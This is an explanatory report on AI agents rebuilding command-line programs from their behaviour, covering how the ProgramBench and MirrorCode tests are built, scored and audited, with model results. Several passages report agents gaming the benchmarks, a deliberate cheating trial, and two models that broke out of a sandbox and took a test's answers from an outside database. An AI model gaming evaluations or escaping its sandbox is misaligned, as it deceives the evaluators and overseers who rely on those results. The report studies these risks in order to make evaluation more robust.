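# AI software replication: rebuilding existing programs from their behaviour, and what it shows about AI capability

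## What it means to replicate a program

Software replication means writing a new program that behaves like an existing one. The existing program is called the *reference program* and the new one the *replica*. Programmers have long done this by hand, sometimes to run the program on a different machine and sometimes because a competitor owned the code. In the past two years, researchers have begun giving AI systems the same job, mainly to find out how large a program these systems can build without help.

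The AI system that does the work is an *agent*, built around a language model that reads and writes text in small pieces called *tokens* (a short word, or part of a longer one). The model on its own only produces text, so ordinary software called a *scaffold* passes its commands to a computer, returns the results, and supplies its instructions and memory. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model with a scaffold that lets it use a terminal, a window for typing commands and reading replies. The agent runs commands, reads the results and edits files until it submits its work. Tokens also serve as a measure of effort. On MirrorCode, a replication benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, one attempt may use up to 10 billion tokens.

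In the strictest form of the task, the agent has *black-box access* to the reference program. It can run the program on any input and see the output, but it cannot read the code.

### A small case: the Unix calendar

The Unix tool `cal` prints calendars. For example, `cal 11 2020` prints November 2020. An agent replicating it would sensibly start with the manual. The Linux version, *cal(1)*, lists seventeen options, including one to start the week on Monday and one to number the days of the year from 1 to 366. It also describes behaviour that is easy to get wrong. `cal 89` prints the year 89, not 1989. The program uses the Julian calendar for early dates and the Gregorian calendar from 3 September 1752, the date of the British changeover. The switch removed eleven days, so 2 September is followed by 14 September in that year.

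An agent can't always replicate a program from its manual alone. The Open Group's *cal*, the entry for the tool in the Unix standard, specifies the dates of the changeover from the Julian to the Gregorian calendar but leaves the output "in an unspecified format". The agent has to run the program to learn how wide the columns are, where the month's name goes and whether lines end in spaces. These details matter because a benchmark such as MirrorCode accepts only output that matches the original exactly, including error messages.

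Manuals can also be wrong, and for years the manuals for `cal` were wrong about September 1752. Franklin (1998), in *cal(1) man page and execution differ*, told the maintainers of NetBSD, a Unix-like operating system, that their manual had ten days disappearing after 3 September, while the program dropped eleven, the 3rd to the 13th. Neumann (2015), in *Wording problem in man cal*, reported the same error in the Linux manual, and a developer agreed to correct it. An agent that relied on either manual could easily have included 3 September in its calendar. Running `cal 9 1752` shows the error, because Thursday the 14th directly follows Wednesday the 2nd in the output.

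Franklin suggested that the maintainers work out which of the two was correct and adjust the other. In a replication task, the program is correct by definition, so the replica has to copy even its oddities and outright bugs. One user filed a report with the FreeBSD project titled *cal(1) command outputs wrong data in September 1752*, but a replica that "fixed" that month would fail the test. Versions of `cal` also differ. On FreeBSD, the option `-s` takes a country code and moves the changeover to that country's date, whereas on Linux it puts Sunday first in the week. The reference program therefore always has to be one particular version of `cal`.

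The agent then writes its code. It needs a rule for finding the weekday of a date, with a leap year every four years under the Julian calendar and three fewer leap years in every four centuries under the Gregorian, plus a special case for September 1752. It runs the same commands on the original program and its own, fixes the first difference it finds, and tries again.

`cal` is one of the easier programs to replicate. In July 2026, the newsletter Import AI (2026) quoted MirrorCode's developers, who thought the leading models of a year earlier could replicate only simpler programs roughly like `cal`.

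### Three goals that are easy to confuse

If the agent had overlooked the Julian calendar and used the Gregorian rule throughout, its replica would be right for every month from October 1752 onwards and wrong for most earlier months. The error would go unnoticed unless someone tried an early year.

Benchmarks measure whether a replica matches the reference program on the tested inputs, which is a weaker standard than matching it on all inputs. The tests are finite, and *ProgramGym* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) points out that passing them shows agreement on the behaviour they cover, not complete equivalence. A single failed test, however, proves that the replica differs from the original.

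How much testing leaves unchecked depends on the program. If `cal` took only a month and a year, there would be 9,999 years of twelve months, or 119,988 possible pages, and a computer could compare every one. But its options can be combined, the Linux version also accepts phrases like "1 week ago", and the machine's language settings change the names of the months, so checking every case isn't feasible. A program that reads files, such as a compression tool or an interpreter for a programming language, has no limit on its possible inputs.

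Most users want a *drop-in replacement*, a replica that people or other software can adopt in place of the original without changing anything else. Comparing outputs does not test everything this requires. The replica must be fast enough, but the ProgramBench tests don't measure running time, memory or disk use, and Yang, Lieret and colleagues note that a replica could match the original's behaviour while running orders of magnitude slower. It must also support the same interfaces and file formats. Other programs may call the original in ways that no command-line test exercises, and a replica of a database program is no use to people if it cannot open their existing databases. Finally, somebody has to repair faults and fix security holes for as long as people rely on the replica.

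These three goals do not form a single progression. A replica could agree with the original on every possible input and still be too slow to use. One that got the year 1100 wrong might still be a good calendar for all its users. A score on a replication benchmark is therefore direct evidence about the tested inputs, and any conclusion about the other two goals needs a separate argument.

### How people did it: the clean room

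*Clean-room* reimplementation is a well-established way for human programmers to replicate a program whose code they may not copy. The best-known example is the replication of the IBM PC's BIOS, the built-in software that starts the machine and connects programs to the hardware. The BIOS was the only proprietary part of the PC, which IBM had otherwise built from off-the-shelf components, so anyone who wanted to sell a compatible machine needed a replica of it.

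In the Internet History Podcast's *An Interview With Compaq Co-Founder and CEO Rod Canion*, Canion described how the computer maker replicated IBM's BIOS. IBM had printed the BIOS code in its manual. Some companies copied it, and IBM's lawyers shut them down. Compaq's lawyers advised that anyone who had even glanced at the code could taint the project, so Compaq used two people. One read IBM's code and wrote a specification of what it did. The other, who had never seen the code, used the specification to write a new BIOS. The Compaq Portable came out in November 1982, after about nine months of work.

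The Computer History Museum credits Columbia, not Compaq, with doing this first. Columbia's engineers also rebuilt the BIOS in a clean room. Compaq took compatibility further than the earlier clones, which ran most IBM PC software, and it had a commercial reason to aim for the drop-in standard. Canion thought a machine that ran only most of the software would not sell, because a buyer could never be confident that the next program would work.

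An agent with black-box access has a harder job than Compaq's second programmer because nobody who has read the code gives it a specification, so it has to write one from the manual and its own experiments. But it may already have seen the original code, which would make the job easier. MirrorCode's reference programs are open source, and Epoch AI thinks the models probably saw the code in training. By the standard of Compaq's lawyers, that would taint the whole project. An evaluator's concern is *memorisation*, where a model reproduces code it saw in training instead of working it out from behaviour.

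### What the agent has to work with

Tasks differ a good deal in what they supply, which affects how hard they are. They usually supply at least the executable (the compiled, runnable form of the reference program) and its manual. ProgramBench sets file permissions so that the agent can run the executable but not read it, which rules out tools that turn machine code back into readable code. The benchmark also provides files that an agent could not reasonably make itself, such as input images for an image-processing program.

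Some tasks also give the agent example tests, each pairing an input with the correct output, so that it can check its work as it goes. MirrorCode does this and holds back about a third of its tests for scoring, while ProgramBench shows the agent no tests. Examples tell the agent roughly which parts of the program the evaluators care about. Without them, it has to decide for itself which inputs to try, and it may never think of trying 1752.

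In other tasks, the agent gets the program's source code and has to translate or restructure it. The agent doesn't have to discover the program's behaviour, because the code already contains every rule, including the obscure ones. It still has to write a great deal of correct code, but that is a different skill from working out what a program does.

An evaluator's options depend partly on whether the reference program's source is open or closed. If it is open, the evaluator can compile it, use the project's own tests and measure how much of the code those tests run. But an agent with internet access could also download the source, which is why ProgramBench and MirrorCode both cut off that access. If the source is closed, outsiders have only the executable and the manual. Memorisation is then less of a concern, but the evaluator cannot see which parts of the program the tests have missed.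 Both benchmarks use open programs but withhold the source from the agent.

### Why evaluators like the task

Replication is attractive mainly because the original program supplies the right answers. Someone who describes a programming task in words has to foresee every question the programmer might ask, and will usually miss a few. In replication, the agent can answer its questions by running the program. Yang, Lieret and colleagues compare this to a developer asking a product manager what should happen when a user gives a certain command. It also makes the tests fair, because the agent could have discovered any behaviour they check by running the same command. The researchers audited their 200 tasks and found no test that used an option missing from the program's documentation.

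A script checks the replica by running both programs on the same input and comparing the results, so grading doesn't require a human or another language model, whose judgement might be unreliable. The replica can be written in any programming language and have any internal structure.

Replicating a whole program can take an agent far longer than the tasks in most coding benchmarks, which involve an hour's or a day's work, such as fixing a single bug. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, many of those benchmarks cap spending on the model at between $1 and $10 per task. A single run of one of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600, and the agent worked for 19 days without human intervention. Epoch AI believes the hardest tasks would take an unaided engineer months. Replication tasks are also plentiful, since almost any open project that compiles into a runnable program can be turned into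 one; Yang, Bao and colleagues built 1,648 of them to train agents.

### From emptied libraries to whole programs

The tests that led to program replication began with Python libraries, which are collections of functions for other programs to call. In *Commit0*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) took 54 of these libraries, emptied the body of every public function, deleted the private functions and asked agents to write the missing code. The agents had each library's documentation and could run its unit tests (small checks on individual functions) as often as they liked. No agent reproduced a whole library. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, passing 29.3% of the tests on a subset of 16 easier libraries, but its results varied widely. It passed 179 of 215 tests on the caching library *cachetools* and none of 851 on the template library *jinja*.

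A year later *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), from ByteDance and several universities, removed the skeleton and the tests. The agent started with an empty folder and one requirements document, averaging about 18,800 tokens, and had to produce a complete library, which the evaluators ran against the original project's hidden tests. The benchmark covered 104 libraries, and the best agents passed about 40% of the tests. Scores have since risen well above that, and *From Repositories to Training Environments* (November 2026) lists 75.3 for Claude Opus 5 and 56.8 for GPT-5.6-sol.

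The agent could not run the original program in either benchmark. Commit0 let it run the unit tests as it worked, but in *NL2Repo-Bench* it had only the written description to work from. The annotators had to document every class and function that the hidden tests would call, because a single omission could make a task impossible. The description therefore gave the agent much of the design, and Yang, Lieret and colleagues object that such tests never show whether a model can decide for itself how to divide up a piece of software. The whole-program benchmarks of 2026 give the agent the running program instead of a description. MirrorCode has 25 reference programs and ProgramBench has 200, ranging from 212 lines to about 2.7 million.

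## How a replica is tested and scored

A benchmark compares a replica with its reference program on only a few hundred or a few thousand inputs. The meaning of the score depends on how the inputs were chosen and what counts as a match. ProgramBench is the easiest case to follow because Yang, Lieret and colleagues describe every step. Its 200 tasks have 248,853 behavioural tests in total, ranging from 224 to 14,645 per task, with a median of 770. An AI agent wrote most of these tests.

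### Building the suite

First, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to compile an open-source project into a working executable and save the commands it used, so that others can repeat the build. The researchers let it spend at most $3 per program on this, plus $3 on writing tests and $3 on removing the source code from the files that later agents will see.

Next, the agent looks for tests it can reuse. Of the 200 projects, 141 have tests, but nearly all of these are unit tests, which can't run on a replica because its functions differ from the original's. The agent can reuse tests that run the whole program from the command line, and these make up 20.5% of the final test suites.

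The agent writes the other 79.5% itself. One of its tests for DuckDB, a database program, creates a file in which Alice has the value 100 and Bob has 200. It imports the file, asks for everyone above 150, and checks that the output contains Bob and not Alice. A test for the compression tool zstd compresses some random bytes, corrupts one byte of the result, and confirms that zstd's integrity check fails.

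Simply asking the agent for a comprehensive test suite worked badly, producing an average of 27.8 tests per program. Six separate requests, each about one kind of behaviour such as help text or configuration files, raised the average to 51.7. The researchers settled on a method that adds a running measure of *test coverage*, the share of the reference program's lines of code that the tests run. The agent writes some tests, sees which lines never ran, and writes more tests to reach them. This produced a median of 750 tests per program. Yang, Bao and colleagues use a similar loop to build ProgramGym's training tasks. They divide each program among several agents and trace unreached code back to the user commands that could run it.

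On a sample of 100 programs, the finished ProgramBench suites ran 79.7% of the code on average, against 56.8% for the tests that came with the projects. Few of those projects have a serious suite of whole-program tests, so Yang, Lieret and colleagues also picked twelve harder programs that do. The agent's tests ran more of the code than the developers' tests for six of them and less for the other six. For Doxygen, FFmpeg, Lazygit and Typst, the shortfall was more than ten percentage points. The tests for FFmpeg, a large audio and video toolkit, ran only 46.7% of its code, so a replica could lack every feature that depends on the rest and still get full marks.

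Even when a test runs a line of code, it may not check everything the line does. Suppose `cal` decides whether a year is a leap year in a single line. A test that prints February 2020 runs that line, so the line counts as covered. But a replica that wrongly treats every century year as a leap year would still pass unless another test printed a month such as February 1900.

### Throwing out bad tests

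An agent told to raise coverage can easily do so by running a command and checking only that nothing crashed. Yang, Lieret and colleagues wrote a linter, a program that scans the test code for weak patterns like this one. Its 21 rules flag tests that check only the exit code (the number a program returns when it finishes, with zero meaning success). They also flag tests that accept either of two answers, suppress their own errors, or search the output for fewer than 15 characters. The agent must then revise the flagged tests. The rules are not absolute, since the DuckDB test above, which the researchers published as a sample, searches for just three letters.

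To measure how much the weak tests mattered, the researchers ran the suites on a dummy, a trivially wrong stand-in for the real program. The dummy passed 18.5% of the tests when the agent worked without these quality checks and 3.7% when it worked with them. The researchers then deleted every test the dummy still passed, which affected 24 tasks. Four leading models of early 2026 scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the filtered tests than on the unfiltered ones, but their ranking stayed the same. The same replica can therefore score very differently on two benchmarks because one group filtered its tests more carefully.

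The last filter runs each test on the reference program several times and removes any test the program doesn't pass every time. ProgramGym applies the same checks and returns the diagnostics to the agent so that it can repair its tests.

The benchmark ignores tests marked as failing on the original program when it scores a replica. One reader of *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, an online critique of the benchmark, found a task with 79 such tests, about 10% of its total, and took this as a sign that something was badly wrong. The filter had caught those tests, as it was meant to, but their number does suggest that the agent was often wrong about how the program behaves, or wrote tests that depended on its own environment. The finished suites also probably under-represent behaviour that varies from run to run, because it is hard to capture in a stable test that passes the filter.

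A test suite that rejects a dummy may still miss subtle faults. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents write tests that catch such faults. They wrote a detailed specification for each of 165 ProgramBench programs and planted faults in copies of it, one per copy, with an average of 74 copies per program. Six agents then wrote test suites from the specifications alone. Claude Opus 5 did best. The original programs passed 96.1% of its tests, so the agent had understood the specifications well, but its suites caught only 55.5% of the planted faults.

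GPT-5.6 Sol caught 37.7% of the planted faults. It missed others because its tests left out combinations of inputs. Uncertainty about the right answer was not the main obstacle, since letting Sol run the original program raised the figure only to 38.1%. For example, the code-search tool ast-grep can search several files in one command. The researchers planted a fault that made it ignore the second file, but Sol's test for that command supplied only one.

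These percentages don't apply directly to ProgramBench's own suites, because Egashira and colleagues built each fault so that at least one ProgramBench test would catch it. The agent that wrote those tests also had the source code and coverage figures to guide it. But line coverage would not have revealed the gap in Sol's tests for ast-grep if the same lines handle the first file and the second. Agent-written suites probably have many gaps like this.

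### What counts as a match

A command-line program can affect things outside itself in four main ways. It prints results to one text stream, called standard output, and error messages to another, called standard error. It also returns an exit code and may create or change files.

MirrorCode's exact-match rule applies to the two text streams. A ProgramBench test can check any of the four, but only checks what the agent wrote into it. The DuckDB test would accept a table with the wrong borders as long as Bob appeared in it. One of the FFmpeg tests is much stricter. It passes a sound recording through the program and requires the copy to be identical to the last byte. A ProgramBench test is therefore sometimes easier to pass than a MirrorCode test on the same command, and a score of 90% on one benchmark isn't equivalent to 90% on the other.

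Exact matching would be unfair in most coding benchmarks. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing such benchmarks, distinguishes the behaviour that a task description requires from incidental choices in the official solution that the description left open. A test that requires one of those choices penalises correct work. A replica, however, must reproduce the original program's incidental choices too. Yang, Lieret and colleagues defend this by arguing that nobody can reliably tell which behaviour is incidental. The eighth decimal place of a result may be irrelevant in one program but vital in one that calculates a satellite's path.

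### Three scores and their arithmetic

To grade a replica, the evaluator compiles the agent's code, runs the held-out tests and counts the passes. Three scores come from the same count:

- A task is *fully resolved* if the replica passes every test. This is the main score on ProgramBench and MirrorCode.
- It is *almost resolved* if the replica passes at least 95% of them.
- The *share of tests passed* gives credit for partial success. ProgramBench works out the share for each task and then averages over tasks, so a program with 224 tests counts as much as one with 14,645.

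The gap between two models can depend heavily on which score is used. On the evaluation company Vals AI's leaderboard in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 passed an average of 87.8% of the tests per ProgramBench task, almost resolved 127 of the 200 tasks and fully resolved 38. GPT-6 Astra's average was only 2.4 points lower, but it fully resolved 11 tasks.

Suppose that a replica has a 0.999 probability of passing each test, independently of the others. Its chance of passing all 770 tests in a median-sized suite is then 0.999⁷⁷⁰, or about 46%. The table gives the same calculation for other suite sizes, including the 2,001 tests for gotree, a bioinformatics program in MirrorCode.

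| Tests in the suite | Chance of passing all, at 0.999 per test | Failures allowed for "almost resolved" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 224 (smallest in ProgramBench) | 80% | 11 |
| 770 (median in ProgramBench) | 46% | 38 |
| 2,001 (gotree) | 14% | 100 |
| 14,645 (largest in ProgramBench) | less than 1 in 2 million | 732 |

An equally good replica is thus far less likely to earn the top score on a program with a long test suite. Full resolution is also very sensitive to small improvements near the top. Raising the chance of passing each test from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the chance of passing all 770 tests from about 1 in 2,300 to almost 1 in 2. A model that improved by less than one percentage point on each test could therefore go from fully resolving almost no such tasks to resolving about half of them. A reader of *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* complained more generally that any benchmark will show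 a sudden jump if it groups its questions and fails the whole group for one mistake.

"Almost resolved" also has a jump, near 95%. On a suite of 770 independent tests, a replica with a 94% chance of passing each one would reach the threshold about 12% of the time, and a replica with a 96% chance would reach it about 92% of the time. The share of tests passed has no such jumps, but it can be high even when a replica has a serious defect. Of the faults that Egashira and colleagues planted, 73% made exactly one ProgramBench test fail. They had selected for faults that failed few tests, so this result doesn't estimate how bugs usually behave. It shows that a program can break a stated requirement and still score above 99%.

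The tests are not independent, though. If a replica lacks a subcommand, every test of that subcommand fails, and if its columns are one space too wide, hundreds of tests may fail together. Suppose the tests come in groups of ten that always pass or fail together. A suite of 770 then amounts to 77 separate tests, and the chance of passing all of them is 93% instead of 46%. Uneven difficulty lowers the chance of a perfect result. If 769 tests are certain to pass and the last one fails 77% of the time, the average pass rate is still 99.9%, but the chance of passing them all is only 23%. The table shows how quickly small error rates add up, but it can't be used to predict how many tasks a particular model will resolve.

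If a replica passes all 770 tests, and the tests were drawn at random, users can conclude with 95% confidence that it fails on less than about 0.4% of inputs, or roughly 1 in 250. A replica with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all (solving (1 − *p*)⁷⁷⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.0039).

This holds only if the tests are random samples of real use, and ProgramBench's aren't. The agent that wrote them targeted code its earlier tests had missed, so obscure options and error messages appear more often than in normal use. Large files and unusual machine settings probably appear less often. The true failure rate in daily use could be well below 0.4% or well above it. Repetition among the tests weakens the result further. If the 770 tests covered only 200 distinct behaviours, the bound would rise to about 1.5%. Epoch AI takes some of MirrorCode's tests from real-world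 data, which should bring them closer to ordinary use, but others come from the original projects or were written with a language model's help.

A more direct way to check a perfect score is to look for a counterexample. *TestJack* calls this a *witness*, a repeatable demonstration that a solution breaks a requirement despite passing the whole suite. In replication, one new input on which the original and the replica reliably differ is enough, whereas in most benchmarks someone has to argue about what the requirement was. Another reader of *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* proposed counting a replica as successful only if a second model, with access to the code of both programs, could not find such an input.

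### Are the tests fair?

The agent that wrote ProgramBench's tests could read the source code, which is hidden from the agent that builds the replica. Yang, Lieret and colleagues accept that some tests therefore check edge cases that are hard to find. They count this as part of the difficulty, since the agent could discover the behaviour by running the right command. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* objects that the agent first has to think of that command. Its extreme example is a program with a backdoor, which behaves normally until someone types a secret string. Finding the string by trial and error would depend far more on luck than on skill.

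In their own audit, the researchers found no undocumented options in the tests. They also looked for output that might depend on how a program is written, such as the last digits of a long calculation. They identified five programs that might produce such output, including the molecular simulator GROMACS, but found no tests that required it.

According to the critique, the tests for seqtk, a tool for processing genetic sequences, use two subcommands that the documentation given to the agent doesn't mention, one that finds runs of a repeated letter and one that counts short sequences. If that is right, the audit missed at least one case. A replica without these subcommands could pass most of the tests but not fully resolve the task. A model that remembered seqtk's source code from training would have an advantage, which the evaluators want to avoid. The critique suggests giving important tests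 up to a hundred times the weight of obscure ones, although someone would then have to decide which tests are important.

Models have since fully resolved dozens of tasks, which counts against the critique's title. But other researchers have also found faults in the tests. Egashira and colleagues reran the suites with two processor cores, 60 GB of memory and a one-hour limit. They removed tests that needed the internet, exceeded these limits or gave inconsistent results, and dropped any program that lost a large part of its suite. That left 165 of the 200 programs, with suites 5.7% smaller on average. Some of these losses may be due to the chosen limits rather than faulty tests.

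They also found 20 programs for which the specifications they had derived from the tests gave the exact source code location of an expected crash, such as line 24 of a particular file. An agent could run the original, see the crash message and copy it into its replica, but the message would then refer to a line of code that the replica doesn't have. The behaviour is observable, as Yang, Lieret and colleagues require, but it is hard to see why anyone would want a model to reproduce it.

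Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* grew out of a broader audit. Vetto builds tasks of this kind itself, so it has an interest in finding fault with existing ones. Vetto lists four kinds of problem: duplicate tests that credit a replica several times for the same behaviour, leaked traces of the original code in the agent's workspace, exploits that earn marks without a genuine rebuild, and unfair tasks. The complaint about exploits has outside support from Snorkel AI (2026), which notes that ProgramBench's own team had written about agents gaming the benchmark even with the internet blocked.

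Vetto responded with a new set of 50 tasks. Five leading models write tests for each program, in up to 15 separate runs in total, and a later step removes duplicates. Some agents inspect the workspace and the tests for faults, while others fix those faults and send the task back for another inspection. A third group of agents tries to cheat. If repairs keep failing, a human reviewer steps in, and humans also decide which tasks to accept.

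The extra models may help less than expected. When Egashira and colleagues combined the test suites of three models, the share of planted faults caught rose only from 54% to 59%. However, their agents had no coverage figures, which Vetto's process uses. Removing duplicates and attacking the tasks are more clearly improvements, because they address problems that a search for undocumented options would never reveal.

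The two audits conflict less than they seem to. Yang, Lieret and colleagues asked whether the tests were fair, meaning that they required nothing an agent could not find out. Vetto asked this too, but also whether the marks were well distributed and whether an agent could cheat. On fairness, the seqtk case supports Vetto.

Experience with another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, suggests that more faults may come to light in ProgramBench. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix problems in existing software, and human reviewers had already screened its 500 tasks. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a second check of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the description. OpenAI had picked tasks that a strong model struggled with, so the rate for the whole benchmark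 could be much lower. But as scores rise on ProgramBench, faulty tests should likewise account for a growing share of the remaining failures, because good replicas will pass the fair tests, and a model stuck at 99% may have nothing left to fix.

### What the scores leave out

In ProgramBench's first round of runs, in spring 2026, agents wrote 36% of their replicas in Python, although the originals were all in compiled languages, which usually run much faster. The tests don't measure speed, so using Python didn't lower a replica's score unless a test timed out. They don't measure memory use either. For example, a replica of a compression tool that loaded a whole file into memory before starting work would pass every test on small files but fail on a file larger than the computer's memory.

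Security is harder to judge from the outside. A replica that reads image files could contain a flaw that lets an attacker take control of the computer with a specially made image. The replica would still give the right output for every ordinary image, so a behavioural test would reveal the flaw only if the test's author had thought to try that sort of attack.

The tests also don't measure how well the code is organised. Yang, Lieret and colleagues compared the replicas that passed at least 75% of their tests with the originals. The median replica had 3 files and 1,173 lines of code, and the median original had 15 files and 3,068 lines. The four models they examined in detail wrote far fewer functions than the human programmers had, and longer ones. Some of the difference in size must come from missing features, because many of these replicas failed a good number of tests. Short code in a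 few files is not necessarily bad, but the way code is organised affects how easily someone can fix a bug in it, and two replicas with the same score could be organised very differently.

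## Benchmark runs with example tests and large budgets

Epoch AI built MirrorCode to find out how large a program an agent can replicate when it has a precise target and a large budget. METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems carry out complex tasks on their own, funded the project and helped develop it. Epoch AI and METR published the first results in April 2026 and released the full benchmark in June.

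### What the agent gets

The 25 reference programs all run from the command line. They include Unix utilities, data query tools, bioinformatics programs, programming language interpreters, cryptography and compression tools, and static analysers, which look for faults in code without running it. Ten are in the "small" group and fifteen are medium or large. Epoch AI also chooses which of six languages the agent must write its replica in. Each program can therefore serve as six tasks, and the 22 programs that Epoch AI has made public provide 132.

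The agent gets the manual, black-box access to the original program, and about two-thirds of the tests. Epoch AI holds back the rest, 34% on average. An agent might write a program that only stores the answers to the tests it can see and prints them, but that program would fail the held-out tests.

The agent can also learn from the example tests what it needs to build. Suppose Epoch AI picks the held-out tests at random, and five tests check a particular option. The chance that all five are held out is 0.34⁵, or less than half a percent, so the agent will almost certainly see that option in use. The chance of missing it rises to about 12% if two tests check it, and to 34% if only one does. An agent working on MirrorCode should therefore rarely overlook a whole feature, but it can easily overlook an odd case that appears in a single test.

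The agent has no internet access, so it can't install other people's libraries. If the program has to read an unusual file format, the agent must also write the code for that, where a human programmer would normally look for an existing library.

Only full resolution counts as success. Because MirrorCode requires an exact match, one wrong character in one test is enough to fail the task.

### How a run proceeds

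The scaffold is a simple one that Epoch AI based on the ReAct agent from Inspect, a software library for testing models. In a ReAct loop, the model reasons about what to do next, calls a tool, reads the result and reasons again. Its four tools are a terminal, a text editor, one that runs its code against the example tests without ending the session, and one that submits the finished work.

The work resembles replicating `cal`, but the agent can find many of its errors by running the example tests. When a test fails, the agent can run the original program on several similar inputs to work out the rule behind the expected output, then change its code and test again. Replicating a large program may take thousands of these steps.

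A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a run that lasts for days produces far more, so the scaffold periodically compresses the agent's history. The agent can still reread the replica's code on disk. But it may lose other information, such as why it treated one odd input differently, and have to work that out again by running the original program.

On Epoch AI's leaderboard, an attempt may last up to seven days and use up to 10 billion tokens. Using them all would take an average of about 16,500 tokens a second, much faster than a model can write, so most of them must be text that the model reads. An agent of this kind rereads its history at every step. With a history of 200,000 tokens, 5,000 steps add up to a billion tokens, even if the agent has written only a small fraction of them.

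To score the agent's code, Epoch AI copies it to a separate sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't contain the original program. A fake replica that passed each input to the original and returned its output would therefore work during development but fail in scoring. Epoch AI also compares the outputs outside the sandbox where the agent worked, so the agent can't tamper with the comparison.

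The researchers also told agents to cheat in one trial, and none succeeded with the current scaffold. A more capable agent might still find a weakness that these missed. In July 2026 Import AI reported that two OpenAI models had broken out of the company's research environment while working on a different test, ExploitGym. They then took the test's solutions from a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data. OpenAI had made these models less likely to refuse hacking tasks, so they were not typical, but the case shows that a sandbox can fail.

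### Results at release

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score at release, solving 56% of tasks, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode* gives 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

Results depended heavily on program size. The Decoder reports that every model could reliably replicate small programs such as uuid, which generates unique identifiers, but that none solved any of the large ones. If each of the 25 programs counts equally, a model that always solved the ten small ones and nothing else would score 40%. Opus 4.7's 56% would then equal solving all the small programs and about four of the other fifteen, while Gemini's 32% would mean it sometimes failed on small programs.

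The models did better collectively than any one did alone. Import AI quotes the MirrorCode paper as finding that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run, and that the best run on four more passed over 99% of the tests. At most ten of those 17 can be small, so agents solved at least seven of the medium and large programs. The count of 17 includes every program that any model solved even once, so it is a better guide to what was possible in mid-2026 than to what a user could expect from one attempt.

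Failed runs typically passed at least 90% of the tests, according to The Decoder. But a replica that fails one test in ten could be getting a whole group of commands wrong, so it is still far from a drop-in replacement.

The paper also reports that Opus 4.7 replicated pkl, Apple's programmable configuration language, which has 61,000 lines of code. This seems to contradict The Decoder's statement that no model solved a large program, but both would be true if Epoch AI classes pkl as medium. That is quite possible, because the number of lines in a project is a poor guide to how much the agent has to write. Another of the programs, qsv_select, has 87,000 lines by the same count but only selects and reorders the columns of a table. Most of those lines presumably belong to other parts of qsv, the toolkit it comes from, so it could be correct but very misleading to say that an agent had replicated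 an 87,000-line program.

### The gotree replica

Epoch AI's main example of success is gotree, a toolkit for working with phylogenetic trees, which show how species or genes descend from common ancestors. It has about 16,000 lines of Go code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI reports that Opus 4.7 replicated it in 14 hours for $251, and estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

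Programs like gotree store trees as text. In a common notation, `((human,chimp),gorilla)` means that humans and chimpanzees are more closely related to each other than either is to gorillas. `(gorilla,(chimp,human))` describes the same tree. A biologist would accept either, but a MirrorCode test passes only if the output matches what the original program prints. The agent must therefore work out details such as how gotree orders branches and rounds their lengths, for every command that outputs a tree.

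The best replicas of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only an edge case in a rarely used command that changes date annotations. Under MirrorCode's rule, gotree is therefore unsolved, although Epoch AI writes that Opus 4.7 "solved it" and explains the failed test in a footnote. Gotree belongs with the four programs whose best runs passed over 99% of the tests but not all of them.

Epoch AI calls the replica near-perfect, which seems fair for the functions that the tests cover. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both replicated gotree to this standard in several languages, for $100 to $400, so the result wasn't one lucky run. The best versions all failed the same test. Random slips should have made different replicas fail different tests, so the shared failure suggests that something about the command being tested is unusually hard to discover. The explanation may be simply that the test was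 held out and no example showed the behaviour, in which case the agents had no reason to suspect that anything was wrong.

The size of the budget also matters. With a $10 limit, as on many other coding benchmarks, the $251 run would have ended after about 4% of its spending, and rebuilding gotree would have seemed far beyond the model's abilities.

### The programs that no agent solved

Eight programs never had a perfect run, and four of these never reached 99%. Agents had the most trouble with ruff, which checks Python code for mistakes and reformats it. They also struggled with giac_subset, a mathematics package, and mailauth, a library for checking that emails are genuine. The likely reasons, discussed below, differ by program. They are inferred from what the programs do, not from a study of the failed runs.

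Ruff has hundreds of rules, many with their own exceptions. The agent can learn a rule's purpose from the manual and still report the problem at the wrong place in the file or in slightly different words. Reformatting is no easier, because where ruff breaks one long line affects the layout of the lines around it. A small error in the replica's method can therefore make the output wrong for many inputs. The possible inputs include every Python file, valid or not.

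Giac does algebra, where a correct answer can take many forms. *x*² − 1 and (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1) are equal, but if giac prints the first, a replica that prints the second fails the test. The form giac prints may depend on the order in which it applies its simplifying steps, so an agent could write excellent mathematical software and still score badly because the software applies those steps in a different order.

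Mailauth depends on digital signatures. To check one, the program standardises the spaces and line endings in a message and then calculates a short code, called a hash, from the result. If the replica leaves in a single extra space, the hash changes completely. The agent learns only that the check failed, not how close its version is to correct. With most other programs, the agent can compare two outputs and see which part is wrong.

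If these explanations are right, more time would help with some failures and not others. An agent could work through ruff's rules for weeks and improve steadily, because each failed example shows something specific to fix. But it could spend just as long on a wrong idea about how giac simplifies expressions and make little progress.

The 19-day, $2,600 run attempted one of the largest tasks. The Decoder reports that no model solved a large program, so this run presumably ended without a perfect score. It is good evidence that an agent can keep working for almost three weeks, but weak evidence that the extra time improves the result.

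The number of days is also a rough measure of effort. The 19-day run lasted about 33 times as long as the gotree run but cost only about ten times as much, averaging about $5.70 an hour against roughly $18. The longer run may have used a cheaper model, or its agent may have spent much of the time waiting for slow programs and tests to finish.

### The paper and the leaderboard

Epoch AI reports MirrorCode scores in two ways, and warns that they are not directly comparable. The scores at release come from the paper. The leaderboard, which Epoch AI updates as new models come out, uses different programs, languages and limits:

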